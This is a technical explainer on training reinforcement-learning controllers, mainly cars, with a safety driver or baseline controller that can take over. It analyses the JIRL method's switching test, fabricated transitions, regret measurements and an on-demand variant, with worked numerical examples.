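# Training a learning controller with a human or baseline that takes over only on demand

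## Training a controller when a human can take over

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. On a physical machine, some errors break things or hurt people, so engineers often use a fallback during training. The fallback is a human or an older controller that takes over when the new controller gets into trouble. In a car, it is often a safety driver, a trained person who watches the controller drive and can take control at any moment.

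*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical training session. A partly trained neural network steered a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, along 250 metres of private road at less than 10 kilometres per hour, while a safety driver kept their hands near the wheel. When the car crossed the edge of the lane, the driver turned the wheel, which disengaged the automation, and then put the car back in the middle of the road for the network to try again. The better of the two versions tested learned to follow the whole stretch after 11 attempts and about 15 minutes.

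Most of the field's terms can be explained using that car. The *state* is the information available to the controller at one step. For the Twizy, this is the image from a single roof camera, the speed and the steering angle. The *action* is the command sent to the machine, here a steering angle and a target speed. A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and the policy in training is the *learner*. The *baseline* is the fallback, which must drive safely enough to rely on but need not drive as well as possible. During a *takeover*, which may last one step or many, the machine executes the baseline's action instead of the learner's. The *reward* is the score for a single step. Kendall and colleagues set it to forward speed and ended the attempt whenever the driver stepped in, so the total reward was the distance covered before a takeover.

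The reward for one step is a poor guide by itself, since a slight drift towards the verge costs nothing until the driver grabs the wheel a moment later. The usual remedy is a second network, the *critic*, which estimates Q(s,a), the future reward after taking action a in state s. Training pushes the estimate towards

Q(s,a) = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action the policy would choose there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Kendall and colleagues chose 0.9, which means that a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one received now. When a takeover ends the attempt, the second term drops to zero, and over repeated updates that loss works its way back to the actions that led up to it.

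Each step produces a *transition*, a record of state, action, reward and next state. The *replay buffer* stores these records so that training can reuse them. *On-policy* learning improves a policy using actions that policy chose, while *off-policy* learning can also use actions from another source, such as an older version of the learner or a human. The Twizy's learner made no use of the driver's corrections, because the attempt ended as soon as the driver touched the controls. It still needed off-policy learning, because random noise on top of the policy's commands made the car try new things. A human's steering usually lies much further from what the learner would have done. Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), who introduced the JIRL training framework in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, note that a baseline's transitions can be used only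 for off-policy learning.

### Why train on the real machine

A learner has to try many actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) says that most algorithms need millions of interactions, which on real hardware take a long time, wear out parts and can end in collisions or falls.

In a driving simulator, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025, *From Learning to Mastery*) trained soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, for a million steps without a human. It accumulated a safety cost of about 7,900, where each collision adds one. Their own method, with a human ready to take over, accumulated about 32 in 50,000 steps, roughly a twelfth as much per step. The human drove for about 30% of those steps, which explains some of the reduction but not all of it.

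A learning controller can cause losses even when nothing crashes. Dey and colleagues give the example of a traffic signal controller at a junction. An engineer would like a more efficient one, but if the replacement performs much worse than the old one while it learns, the jam can spread through a whole city. They call this kind of loss *baseline regret*, which is the shortfall in reward at each step, compared with what the baseline would have received, summed over all steps.

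The obvious alternative is to do all the exploring in a simulator, but the simulator may not be accurate enough. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes as a core assumption that, for most real problems, a simulator good enough to pass for reality is prohibitively expensive to build. With a cheaper one, the controller may learn behaviour that works only in simulation. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for research on learning, describes a behaviour that scored highly in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce. Some conditions are also hard to model. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) give the example of freezing rain, which is hard to predict and simulate, and for which engineers often lack historical data.

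Simulators can still be useful. Kendall and colleagues used one to choose their training settings, then trained the policy from scratch on the road.

Engineers can also train a policy to copy recordings of good human driving, a method known as behaviour cloning. The policy never drives during training, which avoids risk but also leads to a problem called covariate shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains how a small error takes the car to a state that the human driver rarely or never visited. The policy is less accurate there, so its next error tends to be larger, and this repeats until the car reaches a state that the recordings don't cover at all.

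One standard fix, which *LaWanle* (2026) mentions in its survey of driving research, is to add recovery demonstrations, which start from a disturbed position and return to normal. This helps, but someone has to guess in advance which disturbances the learner will cause, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, observes that demonstrations rarely cover the unexpected failures a deployed policy encounters. *LEAD* (2025) narrowed several other differences between a driving policy and the expert it copied, but a meaningful performance gap remained. The paper attributes this gap largely to compounding errors and the inability to recover after leaving the route, and suggests training in which the learner's own actions determine what it sees next.

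Li and colleagues got similar results in a simulator. A policy cloned from 50,000 steps of human driving completed none of the test scenarios, although the human demonstrations had a 97% success rate. Their method with takeovers reached 83% using about 14,800 human steps, which the human supplied in situations the learner had got itself into. A more careful clone would presumably have done better than zero, but the difference is still striking because the takeover method used less than a third as much human data.

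Training on the real machine therefore lets the learner practice on real roads and learn from its own mistakes, and it relies on the fallback to limit the harm those mistakes cause.

### Three kinds of access to the baseline

How much the learner can get from a baseline depends on when the baseline's preferred action is available.

With *every-step access*, the baseline's preferred action is always available. The existing traffic signal controller is a program that returns the action it would take in the current state, whether or not that action will be executed. The main version of JIRL, by Dey and colleagues, assumes this access. At a step without a takeover, the learner receives its own transition and the baseline's preferred action. The training system can therefore measure the disagreement between learner and baseline continuously, including during the long stretches when nothing has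 gone wrong.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how remote staff assist the company's driverless taxis. The staff do not continuously monitor the cars. When the driving system needs information, it sends a request, a person replies with advice, and the system can use the advice or reject it. This is a commercial service rather than a training setup, and the staff give advice rather than steering commands, but a learner with an on-demand human gets help in the same way. At a step where the learner sends no request, it receives only its own transition. The lack of a correction gives no evidence about whether its action was good, because nobody was watching.

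A safety driver acts without waiting for a request. Li and colleagues trained a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University with a driver who could take over at any time using the steering wheel, the pedals or a switch. The run lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, which is about two and three quarter hours, although the paper reports about two. Takeovers were frequent over the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They jumped again at around step 50,000, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By step 80,000, the vehicle could complete the route alone.

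At a step without a takeover, this learner also receives only its own transition, but the fact that the driver did not intervene is weak evidence that the action was acceptable. It does not show what the driver would have done instead, and it is no evidence at all if the driver was looking elsewhere.

The remote operator and the safety driver both provide *on-demand access*, meaning that the baseline supplies actions only during a takeover. Researchers distinguish the two by who decides when a takeover starts and ends. Training is *robot-gated* if the system decides and *human-gated* if the human does. *BlenDAgger* (2026) fits neither category because it blends the human's corrections with the policy's actions, so control never passes fully from one to the other.

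In the robot-gated setting of Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, the rule for requesting help can depend only on the state and the learner's own proposed action, because no human action exists yet. Once the human is driving, the system can use the distance between the human's action and the learner's to decide when to hand control back. They also point out that the human-gated alternative requires someone to monitor the whole of training and be ready to intervene immediately.

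### What "queried" leaves out

Dey and colleagues write that JIRL still applies when the baseline does not supply an action at every step, as long as it "can be queried any time that the baseline control is required". Their example is an autonomous vehicle with an expert safety driver. When the driver does not intervene, the training loop records the baseline's action as *Null*, meaning that none was returned.

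A safety driver decides when to take over without being queried, and the system detects the takeover afterwards. This arrangement can fail if the driver doesn't notice a problem. If the human or baseline instead waits for a query, the learner may not send one in exactly the situation it misjudges. Even when it does, a human may not be ready to take over.

Delay matters much more when a person takes over than when a program does, because a program can reply within the same control step. Waymo reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person to about 43 cars if the whole fleet is out. Its median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way delays of between 100 and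 at least 300 milliseconds, and a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about four metres in 300 milliseconds, which is only the time for a message to travel one way. The operator also needs time to understand the scene and choose what to do.

Several companies told the senator's office that a vehicle that cannot reach an operator in time is often designed to bring itself to a safe condition, typically by pulling off to the side of the road. This suggests that they do not rely on a quick answer. A builder who copies the remote operator but not the automatic stop leaves out the fallback for when nobody replies, and a half-trained learner may not be able to pull over safely. The operator's answer can also be wrong. According to the same report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended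 after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator.

A safety driver in the seat avoids the network delay but still needs time to react. A driver who is supposed to wait for a request also has less reason to be watching when it comes.

### What a builder has to decide

The choices come in roughly this order, since the earlier ones restrict the later ones.

1. Can the system read the baseline's action at every step? If it can, the builder has to decide how much disagreement to allow before the baseline's action replaces the learner's.
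2. If it cannot, what should the training loop do when the baseline returns Null? Any calculation that compares the two actions has lost one of its inputs.
3. Who starts a takeover, and who ends it?
4. What should the learner take from the human's actions? It could imitate them, treat them as ordinary off-policy experience, or do some of both. *Physical AI* recommends logging the proposed action as well as the executed one during a takeover, and this is much easier to arrange before training than after.
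5. Should a takeover cost the learner reward? Kendall and colleagues ended the attempt, which is a penalty in effect, and they worried that a reward of this type could lead a car to avoid difficult manoeuvres such as turning across traffic.
6. How should training treat a takeover that came late, or one that should have happened and did not?
7. What can the builder promise about safety while the learner is still bad at driving, and which assumptions about the baseline does the promise need?
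8. How should the team run the trial on a real vehicle, and which measurements would show that the learner has improved, as opposed to the driver having become more tolerant?

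## The training loop when the baseline suggests an action at every step

The main version of JIRL, which Dey and colleagues first presented at a robotics conference in 2021, needs an action from the baseline at every step. It uses that action to determine who drives, to drive when the learner isn't allowed to, and to calculate how much reward the learner loses for disagreeing with the baseline.

### One pass through the loop

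Take a car on a straight road, with steering on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The learner's policy is *stochastic*, meaning that it gives a probability distribution over steering angles, from which the system samples one. A single pass through JIRL's loop goes like this:

1. The system reads the baseline's action a_b. Here it is 0, which keeps the wheel straight.
2. A switching test compares a_b with the learner's policy and decides whether the learner may act.
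3. If the learner passes, the system samples an action from its policy and executes that. Otherwise it executes a_b.
4. The car moves, and the system stores the real transition, whoever was driving.
5. If the baseline was driving, the system also samples an action a_rl from the learner's policy, say 0.2, and stores a second transition. This *fabricated transition* claims that the learner steered 0.2 and that the car ended up where the baseline's action took it, for a lower reward than the car really received.

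The underlying learning algorithm then trains on both transitions. JIRL works with any off-policy algorithm that has a stochastic policy, and Dey and colleagues chose soft actor-critic (SAC).

The loop adds the fabricated transition because the real one contains no information about the action the learner chose. Suppose the learner chose 0.2, but the baseline steered straight and earned a reward of 1. The critic can now estimate the value of steering straight, but its estimate for 0.2 is still a guess. If that guess is too high, the learner will keep choosing 0.2. The fabricated transition gives the critic a lower value for 0.2, so training shifts the policy towards the baseline's action.

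The algorithm printed by Dey and colleagues triggers step 5 when the executed action equals the baseline's. This works for continuous steering, because an action sampled from the learner almost never matches the baseline's exactly. With a short list of discrete actions, the learner will often choose the same action as the baseline, and the loop then adds a fabricated transition even though nobody took over. It is safer to store a flag for who was driving.

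### Testing whether the learner may act

The switching test begins with a quantity called the *divergence*, which the system calculates at each step:

ρ = H(π(·|s)) + ‖a_b − E[a_rl]‖

H is the entropy of the learner's policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different actions. It is high when the learner has not settled on what to do. The other term is the distance between the baseline's action and the learner's average action. The learner may act if

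∏ π(a_b | s) > C ∏ ρ

where π(a_b | s) is the probability that the learner would choose the baseline's action, and both products run over the same recent steps. For continuous actions, this is a probability density, which can be greater than 1. C is a constant that the builder sets, and a lower value gives the learner control more often.

Suppose the learner's distribution is a bell curve centred on 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the baseline's steering action is 0. The density at the baseline's action is about 1.26. The entropy is about 0.21 and the distance is 0.1, which add up to a divergence of 0.31. With C set to 1, the learner passes the test comfortably. If the curve were centred on 0.5, the density would fall to 0.33 and the divergence would rise to 0.71, so the baseline would drive.

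The test covers several steps because Dey and colleagues found that small differences between the learner's actions and the baseline's add up. In their driving task, the learner could gradually steer the car off the road without differing much from the baseline at any one step. They took the idea for the test from EnsembleDAgger, an earlier imitation learning method, and extended it to cover a window of steps. The window reaches back K steps or to the last change of control, whichever is shorter, so the test ignores anything that happened before the learner regained control.

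To see how this detects a drift, suppose that C is 0.5 and the density is 0.9 times the divergence at every step. On the first step, 0.9 is greater than 0.5, so the learner passes. By the seventh step, the product has fallen to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and the baseline takes over. If C is above 1, a longer window can instead help the learner pass. With C at 2 and a steady ratio of 1.1, the learner fails on the first step but would pass once the window covered eight steps, so K and C need to be chosen together.

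A good value of K also depends on how easily the machine recovers from a mistake. Dey and colleagues recommend a low K when the machine can easily return to states the baseline would visit, and a high K when a chain of small errors can lead to states the baseline would never visit. They used 5 to 10 for lane following and 1 to 3 for a walking robot. For a pendulum and a lunar lander, any K from 1 to 5 gave similar results.

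The formula can fail as the learner becomes more confident, because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. For a bell curve, this happens once the standard deviation drops below about 0.24. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the entropy is about −0.88, so the divergence would still be negative if the learner's average steering differed from the baseline's by 0.8, which is 40% of the whole range. A test on one step would then let the learner act, because any density is greater than a negative number. Over two such steps, the negative divergences multiply to a positive number, and the test can give the opposite result. A builder should at least set a small positive floor for ρ.

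### What the fabricated transition teaches

JIRL calculates the lower reward as

r_p = r − |r| (1 − exp(−‖a_b − a_rl‖ / σ²))

where r is the reward the car really received and σ² controls how strict the imitation is. These are the results for σ² = 0.1:

| Distance between the two actions | r = 1 | r = 0 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0 | −1.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | −1.86 |

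Values of σ² between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well in all the experiments. With σ² at 0.01, the learner loses 86% of a positive reward at a distance of 0.02.

An earlier approach for discrete actions subtracted a constant amount from the reward whenever the learner disagreed with the baseline. This does not carry over well to steering, because a learner that differs slightly from the baseline would lose as much as one that differs by half a turn, and so would get no indication of which way to move. JIRL's reduction shrinks to zero as the two actions approach each other. Dey and colleagues call the function Gaussian, but the printed formula does not square the distance, so it penalizes small differences much more. At a difference of 0.02, the printed formula leaves 0.82 of the reward, while a squared distance would leave 0.996.

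As the middle column of the table shows, when the reward is 0, the reduction is also 0, and the fabricated transition no longer favours the baseline's action. In a task that gives a reward only on completion, this would happen at nearly every step. Dey and colleagues also gave a fixed penalty of −1 to transitions that led to the baseline taking control, because it made learning slightly faster. This penalty partly compensates for the missing reduction. All of their reported results include it, so they do not show how well the formula works by itself.

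A more basic problem is that the fabricated transition has the wrong next state. Suppose the car earns 1 at every step and the discount γ is 0.9, so continuing to drive safely is worth 10. The critic's target for the baseline's action is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. For the learner's action of 0.2, it is 0.14 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.14. But if steering 0.2 would have put the car in a ditch and ended the attempt, the correct target would be at most 1. The critic learns that the baseline's action is better, but not how dangerous the learner's action would have been.

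The error can also go the other way, because the fabricated transition penalizes 0.2 even if it was the better action. Dey and colleagues acknowledge that these transitions may bias the learner away from the best policy. They say that JIRL can be guaranteed to reach that policy only if the underlying algorithm has the same guarantee and eventually trains exclusively on transitions from the learner's own driving. They therefore recommend a replay buffer of limited size, which discards old transitions as new ones arrive. After the last takeover, a buffer that holds 100,000 transitions needs 100,000 new ones before it contains only the learner's own driving.

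### Measuring baseline regret

Dey and colleagues define the baseline regret of a policy π as

R(π) = E[ Σ max(r_b − r, 0) ]

where r is the reward under π at each step and r_b is the reward at the same step of a separate run under the baseline. The max means that good steps do not make up for bad ones. If the baseline earns 1 and 1 while the learner earns 0 and 2, the totals are equal but the regret is 1. This suits a traffic signal, where a jam in the morning is still a jam if the afternoon goes well. It also means that chance differences count. If the two runs are independent and the rewards vary at random, even a perfect copy of the baseline builds up some regret.

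They measured this on five tasks. Three used standard simulations, in which the learner had to swing up a pendulum, land a lunar probe and make a two-legged robot walk (Walker-2D). The other two were lane-following tasks, one in the driving simulator CARLA and one on a JetRacer, a small self-driving car with an onboard computer. For each task, they trained five copies of JIRL and five of plain SAC.

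They also compared JIRL with TRPO and PPO, two algorithms that limit how far the policy can change in one update. Both started from a policy that imitated the baseline, so one might expect their performance to stay close to the baseline's. The last column gives the result of whichever did better.

| Task | JIRL, learner in control 0–50% of the time | JIRL, 50–100% | JIRL, after full handover | JIRL total | TRPO or PPO |
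|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 3,071 | 396 | 0 | 3,467 | 37,290 |
| Lunar lander | 2,044 | 819 | 0 | 2,863 | 60,744 |
| Lane following (CARLA) | 13.6 | 178.4 | 0 | 192 | – |
| Lane following (JetRacer) | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 3.5 | – |
| Walker-2D | 10 | 188 | 16,616 | 16,814 | 33,039 |

The rewards have different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The improvement is largest on the lunar lander, where the regret is about one twenty-first as large. TRPO and PPO have no figures for the lane-following tasks because neither reached the baseline's performance there.

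Compared with plain SAC, JIRL reduced regret by a factor of 8 on the pendulum and 400 on the JetRacer. The pendulum result suggests that TRPO was a fairly weak comparison. TRPO started by imitating a baseline and had a regret of 37,290, while plain SAC had no baseline to help it and had a regret of about 28,000, eight times JIRL's.

Walker-2D is the most useful row for a builder. JIRL halved the regret, but almost 99% of what remained came after the learner had taken full control. The switching test stopped triggering takeovers while the learner still performed well below the level that plain SAC eventually reached. Dey and colleagues report that a larger K would have reduced the regret considerably but made learning much slower. A falling takeover rate is therefore poor evidence that the learner is ready, at least when the test is this lenient.

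### The two cars

On the JetRacer, the baseline took 13.5 seconds per lap. After 45 minutes of training with JIRL, the car averaged 9.4 seconds, a 30% improvement. Total regret was only 3.5, so the car seldom did much worse than the baseline during training.

In CARLA, JIRL did not beat its baseline, a neural network that the team had trained on an expert human's driving. The baseline was already very good at the task, and SAC could not improve on the expert with a reward similar to the one Kendall and colleagues had used. Dey and colleagues explain that a learner can beat a human demonstrator if the reward favours higher speed, as it did on the JetRacer.

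The JetRacer's baseline was also easier to beat, because the team had deliberately given it a suboptimal one. Its lap times show that JIRL can improve a real vehicle's driving quickly when the baseline leaves room for improvement. They are much weaker evidence about training beside a skilled safety driver, for which the CARLA result is probably the better guide.

### Why JIRL has no regret bound

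JIRL has no upper limit on baseline regret, and Dey and colleagues argue that no method can have one without further assumptions. Their argument uses the *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payoffs. A bandit is a control task with a single state, where each lever is an action that leads back to that state and the payoff is the reward. A limit that held for every control task would therefore also hold for every bandit, which earlier theoretical work rules out.

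The problem is hard because the player can learn a lever's reward only by pulling it. A player who always pulled the baseline's lever would do worse than the baseline only by chance, so the argument concerns learners that also look for a better lever, as anyone who wants to improve on an existing controller must.

### Later designs

Driving researchers have since used *shadow mode*, in which one controller runs in the background while another drives. In *TakeAD* (2025), the learned policy drives in CARLA while a rule-based expert runs in the background. The expert takes over if, for example, it detects a possible collision ahead, and it keeps control for two seconds so that the car can return to a stable state. The system records both controllers' actions during the takeover, and the policy later trains on these recordings using a method based on preferences between actions. This avoids JIRL's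 false next state, because a preference for the expert's action doesn't include a next state for the policy's action.

The term also covers the reverse arrangement, in which the baseline drives and the learner runs in the background. As the learner improves, it takes control in more states, and the baseline keeps control where the learner cannot do better. As in JIRL, regret stays low because the learner drives little while it is still bad at driving.

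*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) also generates both actions at every step but uses a different switching test. The system executes the learner's action if the critic rates it higher, by a small margin, than the best value recorded so far in the attempt. Otherwise, the system picks between the two actions at random, and the probability of picking the learner's falls as the attempt goes on. In a simulated underwater vehicle, this probability started at 80% and fell to about 6.5% by step 500 of 1,500. A fixed schedule raised it from one attempt to the next until it was 100% at every step, and the baseline took no further part after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps.

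The vehicle had to reach a target at the surface. Its baseline got there but often went straight through a contaminated zone. Bolychev and colleagues also tested a robot that could collect treasure on the way to its goal. In both tasks, their method reached the goal more often than the methods they compared it with, both during training and after the baseline was removed. Its success rate dipped slightly near the end, which they attribute to losing the baseline's corrections.

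This method stores no fabricated transitions, so it does not push the learner towards imitation or fill the buffer with false outcomes. But the schedule removes the baseline at a fixed time without checking whether the learner is ready, and on a real vehicle someone would have to check that first.

Bolychev and colleagues compared their method with *residual reinforcement learning*, which executes the sum of the baseline's action and a correction from the learner instead of switching between the two. The controller therefore needs an action from the baseline at every step, even after training.

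The critic-based test also uses only the state, the learner's proposed action and the critic, so the system needs the baseline's action only when it is going to execute that action. This matters when the baseline is a human. JIRL's test needs the baseline's action in advance to calculate the distance. Even so, a human could not simply replace the program in the newer method, because control may switch between the learner and the baseline at any step, and a driver cannot take and release the wheel 50 times a second.

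*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. The learner requests help when it is unusually uncertain about the situation or about the risk of its intended action. The expert then keeps control for several steps, after which the learner makes no requests for a period. A fixed budget limits the total number of requests. In CARLA, at junctions without traffic lights, the method improved the success rate by 5 to 7% over the same algorithm without an expert. The learner's uncertainty plays a role similar to that of entropy in JIRL's test, but the method does not measure how much the learner and expert disagree before the expert takes over, so a learner that is confidently wrong may never ask for help.

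## The training loop when the baseline sometimes returns no action

Dey and colleagues record a Null when the safety driver is only watching, and they replace JIRL's switching test with a check for Null. The learner drives if the baseline's action is Null, and otherwise the baseline drives.

### The revised loop

With both changes made, the loop looks like this:

```
for each step:
    a_b ← the driver's action, or Null if the driver is not intervening
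    if a_b is Null:
        a ← a sample from the learner's policy in state s
    else:
        a ← a_b
    execute a, then observe reward r and next state s′
    train on (s, a, r, s′)                      # real transition
    if a_b is not Null:
        a_rl ← a sample from the learner's policy in state s
        r_p ← r − |r| (1 − exp(−‖a_b − a_rl‖ / σ²))
        train on (s, a_rl, r_p, s′)             # fabricated transition
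    s ← s′, or reset if the attempt has ended
```

Here, "train on" means adding the transition to the replay buffer.

With the new test, the builder no longer has to choose C and K, and a learner with negative entropy cannot break the test. The new test also fixes the problem with discrete actions, because a_b is Null whenever the learner drives and so cannot match the executed action. The learner also gets more freedom, because a driver can let it take a different line through a bend, where the original test might have stopped it for disagreeing.

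Dey and colleagues describe this as a minimal change, which is true of the code, but they did not test it. In all five of their experiments, the baseline was a fixed policy or a neural network that could return an action at every step. They also list access to the baseline at every time step on their project page, and describe the accompanying technical report as an account of the settings behind the paper's results. The regret figures and lap times are therefore only indirect evidence about training with a safety driver. The effects of the change can only be predicted from the printed algorithm.

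### What the loop can no longer calculate

Without the baseline's action, the system cannot calculate how far the learner's action is from the baseline's, or how likely the learner was to choose the baseline's action, so it cannot run the original multi-step test. It can still calculate the learner's entropy, which a builder could show to the driver as a warning, but the new test does not use it.

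The driver therefore becomes responsible for noticing slow drift. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, with 85 centimetres on each side, and the learner drifts to the right by 2 centimetres per step, at ten steps per second. In the earlier example of a small, steady disagreement, the original test handed control to the baseline on the seventh step, when this car would have moved less than 15 centimetres. The car would take more than four seconds to reach the line. A good driver will probably react between those two points, but the driver can see only where the car is going, while the original test could measure the disagreement before the car had moved far.

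The learner also gets less correction. Both versions of the loop fabricate transitions only while the baseline is driving. In the original, too much disagreement makes the baseline take over, and the resulting records reduce the disagreement. With a safety driver, this happens only if the disagreement is bad enough for the driver to step in. A learner that weaves gently within its lane may never trigger a takeover, and a reward for forward speed, which Kendall and colleagues used, doesn't discourage weaving either.

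The two loops differ most at the start of training. An untrained policy might spread its probability evenly over the steering range from −1 to 1. Its density at every angle is then 0.5 and its entropy is about 0.69. If the baseline steers straight ahead, the distance term is zero, because the learner's average action is also zero. With C set to 1, the original test compares 0.5 with 0.69 and lets the baseline drive. In Dey and colleagues' training curves, the learner's share of control is also lowest at the start. In the new loop, the same untrained policy has control from the first step until the driver takes the wheel.

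### Pre-training the learner on demonstrations

The obvious remedy is to train the learner on recordings of the driver before it controls the car. After this training, the learner has to be predictable enough that the person in the seat can supervise it without holding the wheel the whole time, but it doesn't have to drive well.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, which simulated a robot fitting prefabricated windows into a wall with 2 millimetres of clearance on each side. The policy first learned from demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot remotely. It then went through a warm-up phase without updates, followed by online training during which an installer could take over. In each of two experiments, the robot was seating every window by itself by the end of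 three hours of online training. The installer supervised for 12 minutes in one experiment and 15 in the other, or about 7 to 8% of the training time. These figures can't be used to estimate how much supervision a vehicle would need, because a jammed window in a simulator is a much milder failure than a car leaving the road.

The warm-up phase addresses a weakness of pre-training by behaviour cloning, which trains the policy but not the critic. The critic therefore starts with more or less arbitrary estimates. Online training moves the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, so a bad critic can undo much of the imitation within a few updates. Jin and colleagues explain that a short period of data collection before the updates begin can adapt the critic to the situations the policy will meet online.

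Dey and colleagues saw signs of a related problem in TRPO and PPO, which both started from an imitation of the baseline. On the pendulum and the walking robot, performance could fall at first, which they attribute to the baseline's behaviour covering too few different situations. The training curves for TRPO and PPO leave out the imitation, which would have made them about ten times as long.

Another way to preserve what the learner gained from imitation is to keep training it on the demonstrations. *IN–RIL* (2025) alternates imitation updates with reinforcement learning updates during online training, and reports less performance collapse across 14 simulated robot tasks. In one manipulation task, this raised the success rate from 12% to 88%. A builder using JIRL would need to store the demonstrations separately, because the limited replay buffer that Dey and colleagues recommend would eventually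 discard them. The builder would also have to phase out the imitation updates at some point for the learner to outperform the driver.

Pre-training is not always necessary. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two real robots that learned from scratch to navigate safely and to follow a person in 15 minutes, with a human who could intervene. Skipping pre-training is reasonable if the machine is slow and light enough for a person to correct almost any mistake, which is not true of a car at road speed.

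A policy cloned from the driver can also serve as the baseline in the original loop, because it can return an action at every step. The human stays as a second fallback behind it, and the original test can again hold back an untrained learner. Dey and colleagues used a clone of this kind as their baseline in CARLA. The clone doesn't have to be very good to help. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses an existing policy as a guide to speed up early training, requires only that the guide can choose actions from observations and performs better than random. Safety is a stricter requirement. A clone is least reliable in situations the driver never recorded, so the human still has to cover those.

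### Six steps of lane keeping

Suppose the car is drifting right, towards a barrier beside the lane. Negative numbers mean steering left, the reward is 1 for each step the car stays on the road, and σ² is 0.1. The driver watches for three steps, steers for two and then lets go. Each record in the table gives the state, action, reward and next state.

| Step | Driver returns | Learner's sampled action | Records stored |
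|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Null | 0.05 | Real: (s₁, 0.05, 1, s₂) |
| 2 | Null | 0.10 | Real: (s₂, 0.10, 1, s₃) |
| 3 | Null | 0.10 | Real: (s₃, 0.10, 1, s₄) |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.10 (not executed) | Real: (s₄, −0.30, 1, s₅); fabricated: (s₄, −0.10, 0.14, s₅) |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.08 (not executed) | Real: (s₅, −0.10, 1, s₆); fabricated: (s₅, −0.08, 0.82, s₆) |
| 6 | Null | 0.00 | Real: (s₆, 0.00, 1, s₇) |

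The six steps produce eight records. The actions in steps 1 to 3, which steered the car towards the barrier, all get the full reward of 1. The loop penalizes only the actions the learner would have chosen after the driver took over, and those would have steered left, but not sharply enough.

The table leaves out the fixed penalty of −1 from Dey and colleagues' experiments because the printed loop doesn't include it. The penalty would most naturally apply to step 3. Steps 1 and 2 would keep their full reward with or without it, and only the critic could connect them to what happened later.

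At step 6, the learner gets control back as soon as the driver lets go. The original test would first have compared the two policies again.

### Why the fabricated transition fails at a hazard

Suppose that the learner's action at step 4 would have hit the barrier and ended the attempt with a reward of 0. The driver's action avoids the barrier and leads to s₅, which the critic values at 50. With a discount of 0.99, the critic's targets are:

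- driver's action: 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5
- learner's action, from the fabricated transition: 0.14 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.6
- learner's action, if the crash had been recorded: 0

As with the ditch in the earlier example, the fabricated transition ranks the two actions correctly but does not show how dangerous the learner's action would have been. Choosing a smaller σ² does not help much, because the gap between the first two targets is the amount that JIRL deducts from the reward, and that amount can never be more than |r|. Here the gap is at most 1, whether the learner's action would have scraped a tyre or destroyed the car.

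The small gap matters even though the ranking is correct. It is less than 2% of the values themselves, so a small error in the critic could reverse the ranking. It also directly affects soft actor-critic, which rewards randomness and aims for a policy that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is a setting called the temperature. With α at 1, a gap of 0.86 makes the driver's action only about 2.4 times as likely as the one that hits the barrier. With α at 0.2, it is about 75 times as likely, which still leaves too high a chance of a crash. With the correct gap of about 50, the learner would almost never choose the crash at either temperature.

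The error also spreads to earlier steps. The critic's target for step 3 depends on the value of the action the learner would take next. If that action is −0.10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 49.6, or about 50.1. With the crash recorded correctly, it would be 1. The learner therefore gets little warning that it was steering towards a crash. A high value for step 3 is correct only once the learner has learned to swerve as the driver did.

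The original loop also fabricates transitions with false next states, but many of them do little harm. When the baseline drives along an empty, straight road because the learner is still uncertain, the learner's action would often have taken the car to almost the same place. A safety driver takes over mainly when the learner is about to do something dangerous, and the learner's action would then have led somewhere very different. The null version therefore fabricates fewer transitions, but mostly in situations where the next states are most wrong.

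### Three possible repairs

The loop could replace the fabricated transition with a record that ends the attempt. At step 4, it would store the learner's action of −0.10 with a reward of 0 or less and no next state. The critic's target would then be 0 or less, and repeated updates would make its values for steps 1 to 3 reflect the danger too.

However, this treats every takeover as a crash. At step 5, the driver was only straightening the car, and the learner's action of −0.08 was almost the same as the driver's −0.10. A terminal record there would set the critic's target at 0 for the learner's action and about 50 for the driver's. The builder should therefore add at most one terminal record per takeover, at the first step. Even that penalizes the learner too much when a cautious driver has stepped in early.

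Another option is to leave out the fabricated transition and store only what really happened. The buffer then contains no false data, but it has no record of the learner's action at step 4, so the critic has to estimate that action's value from similar situations. If the estimate is too high, the learner will try the action again, causing another near miss even if the driver corrects it.

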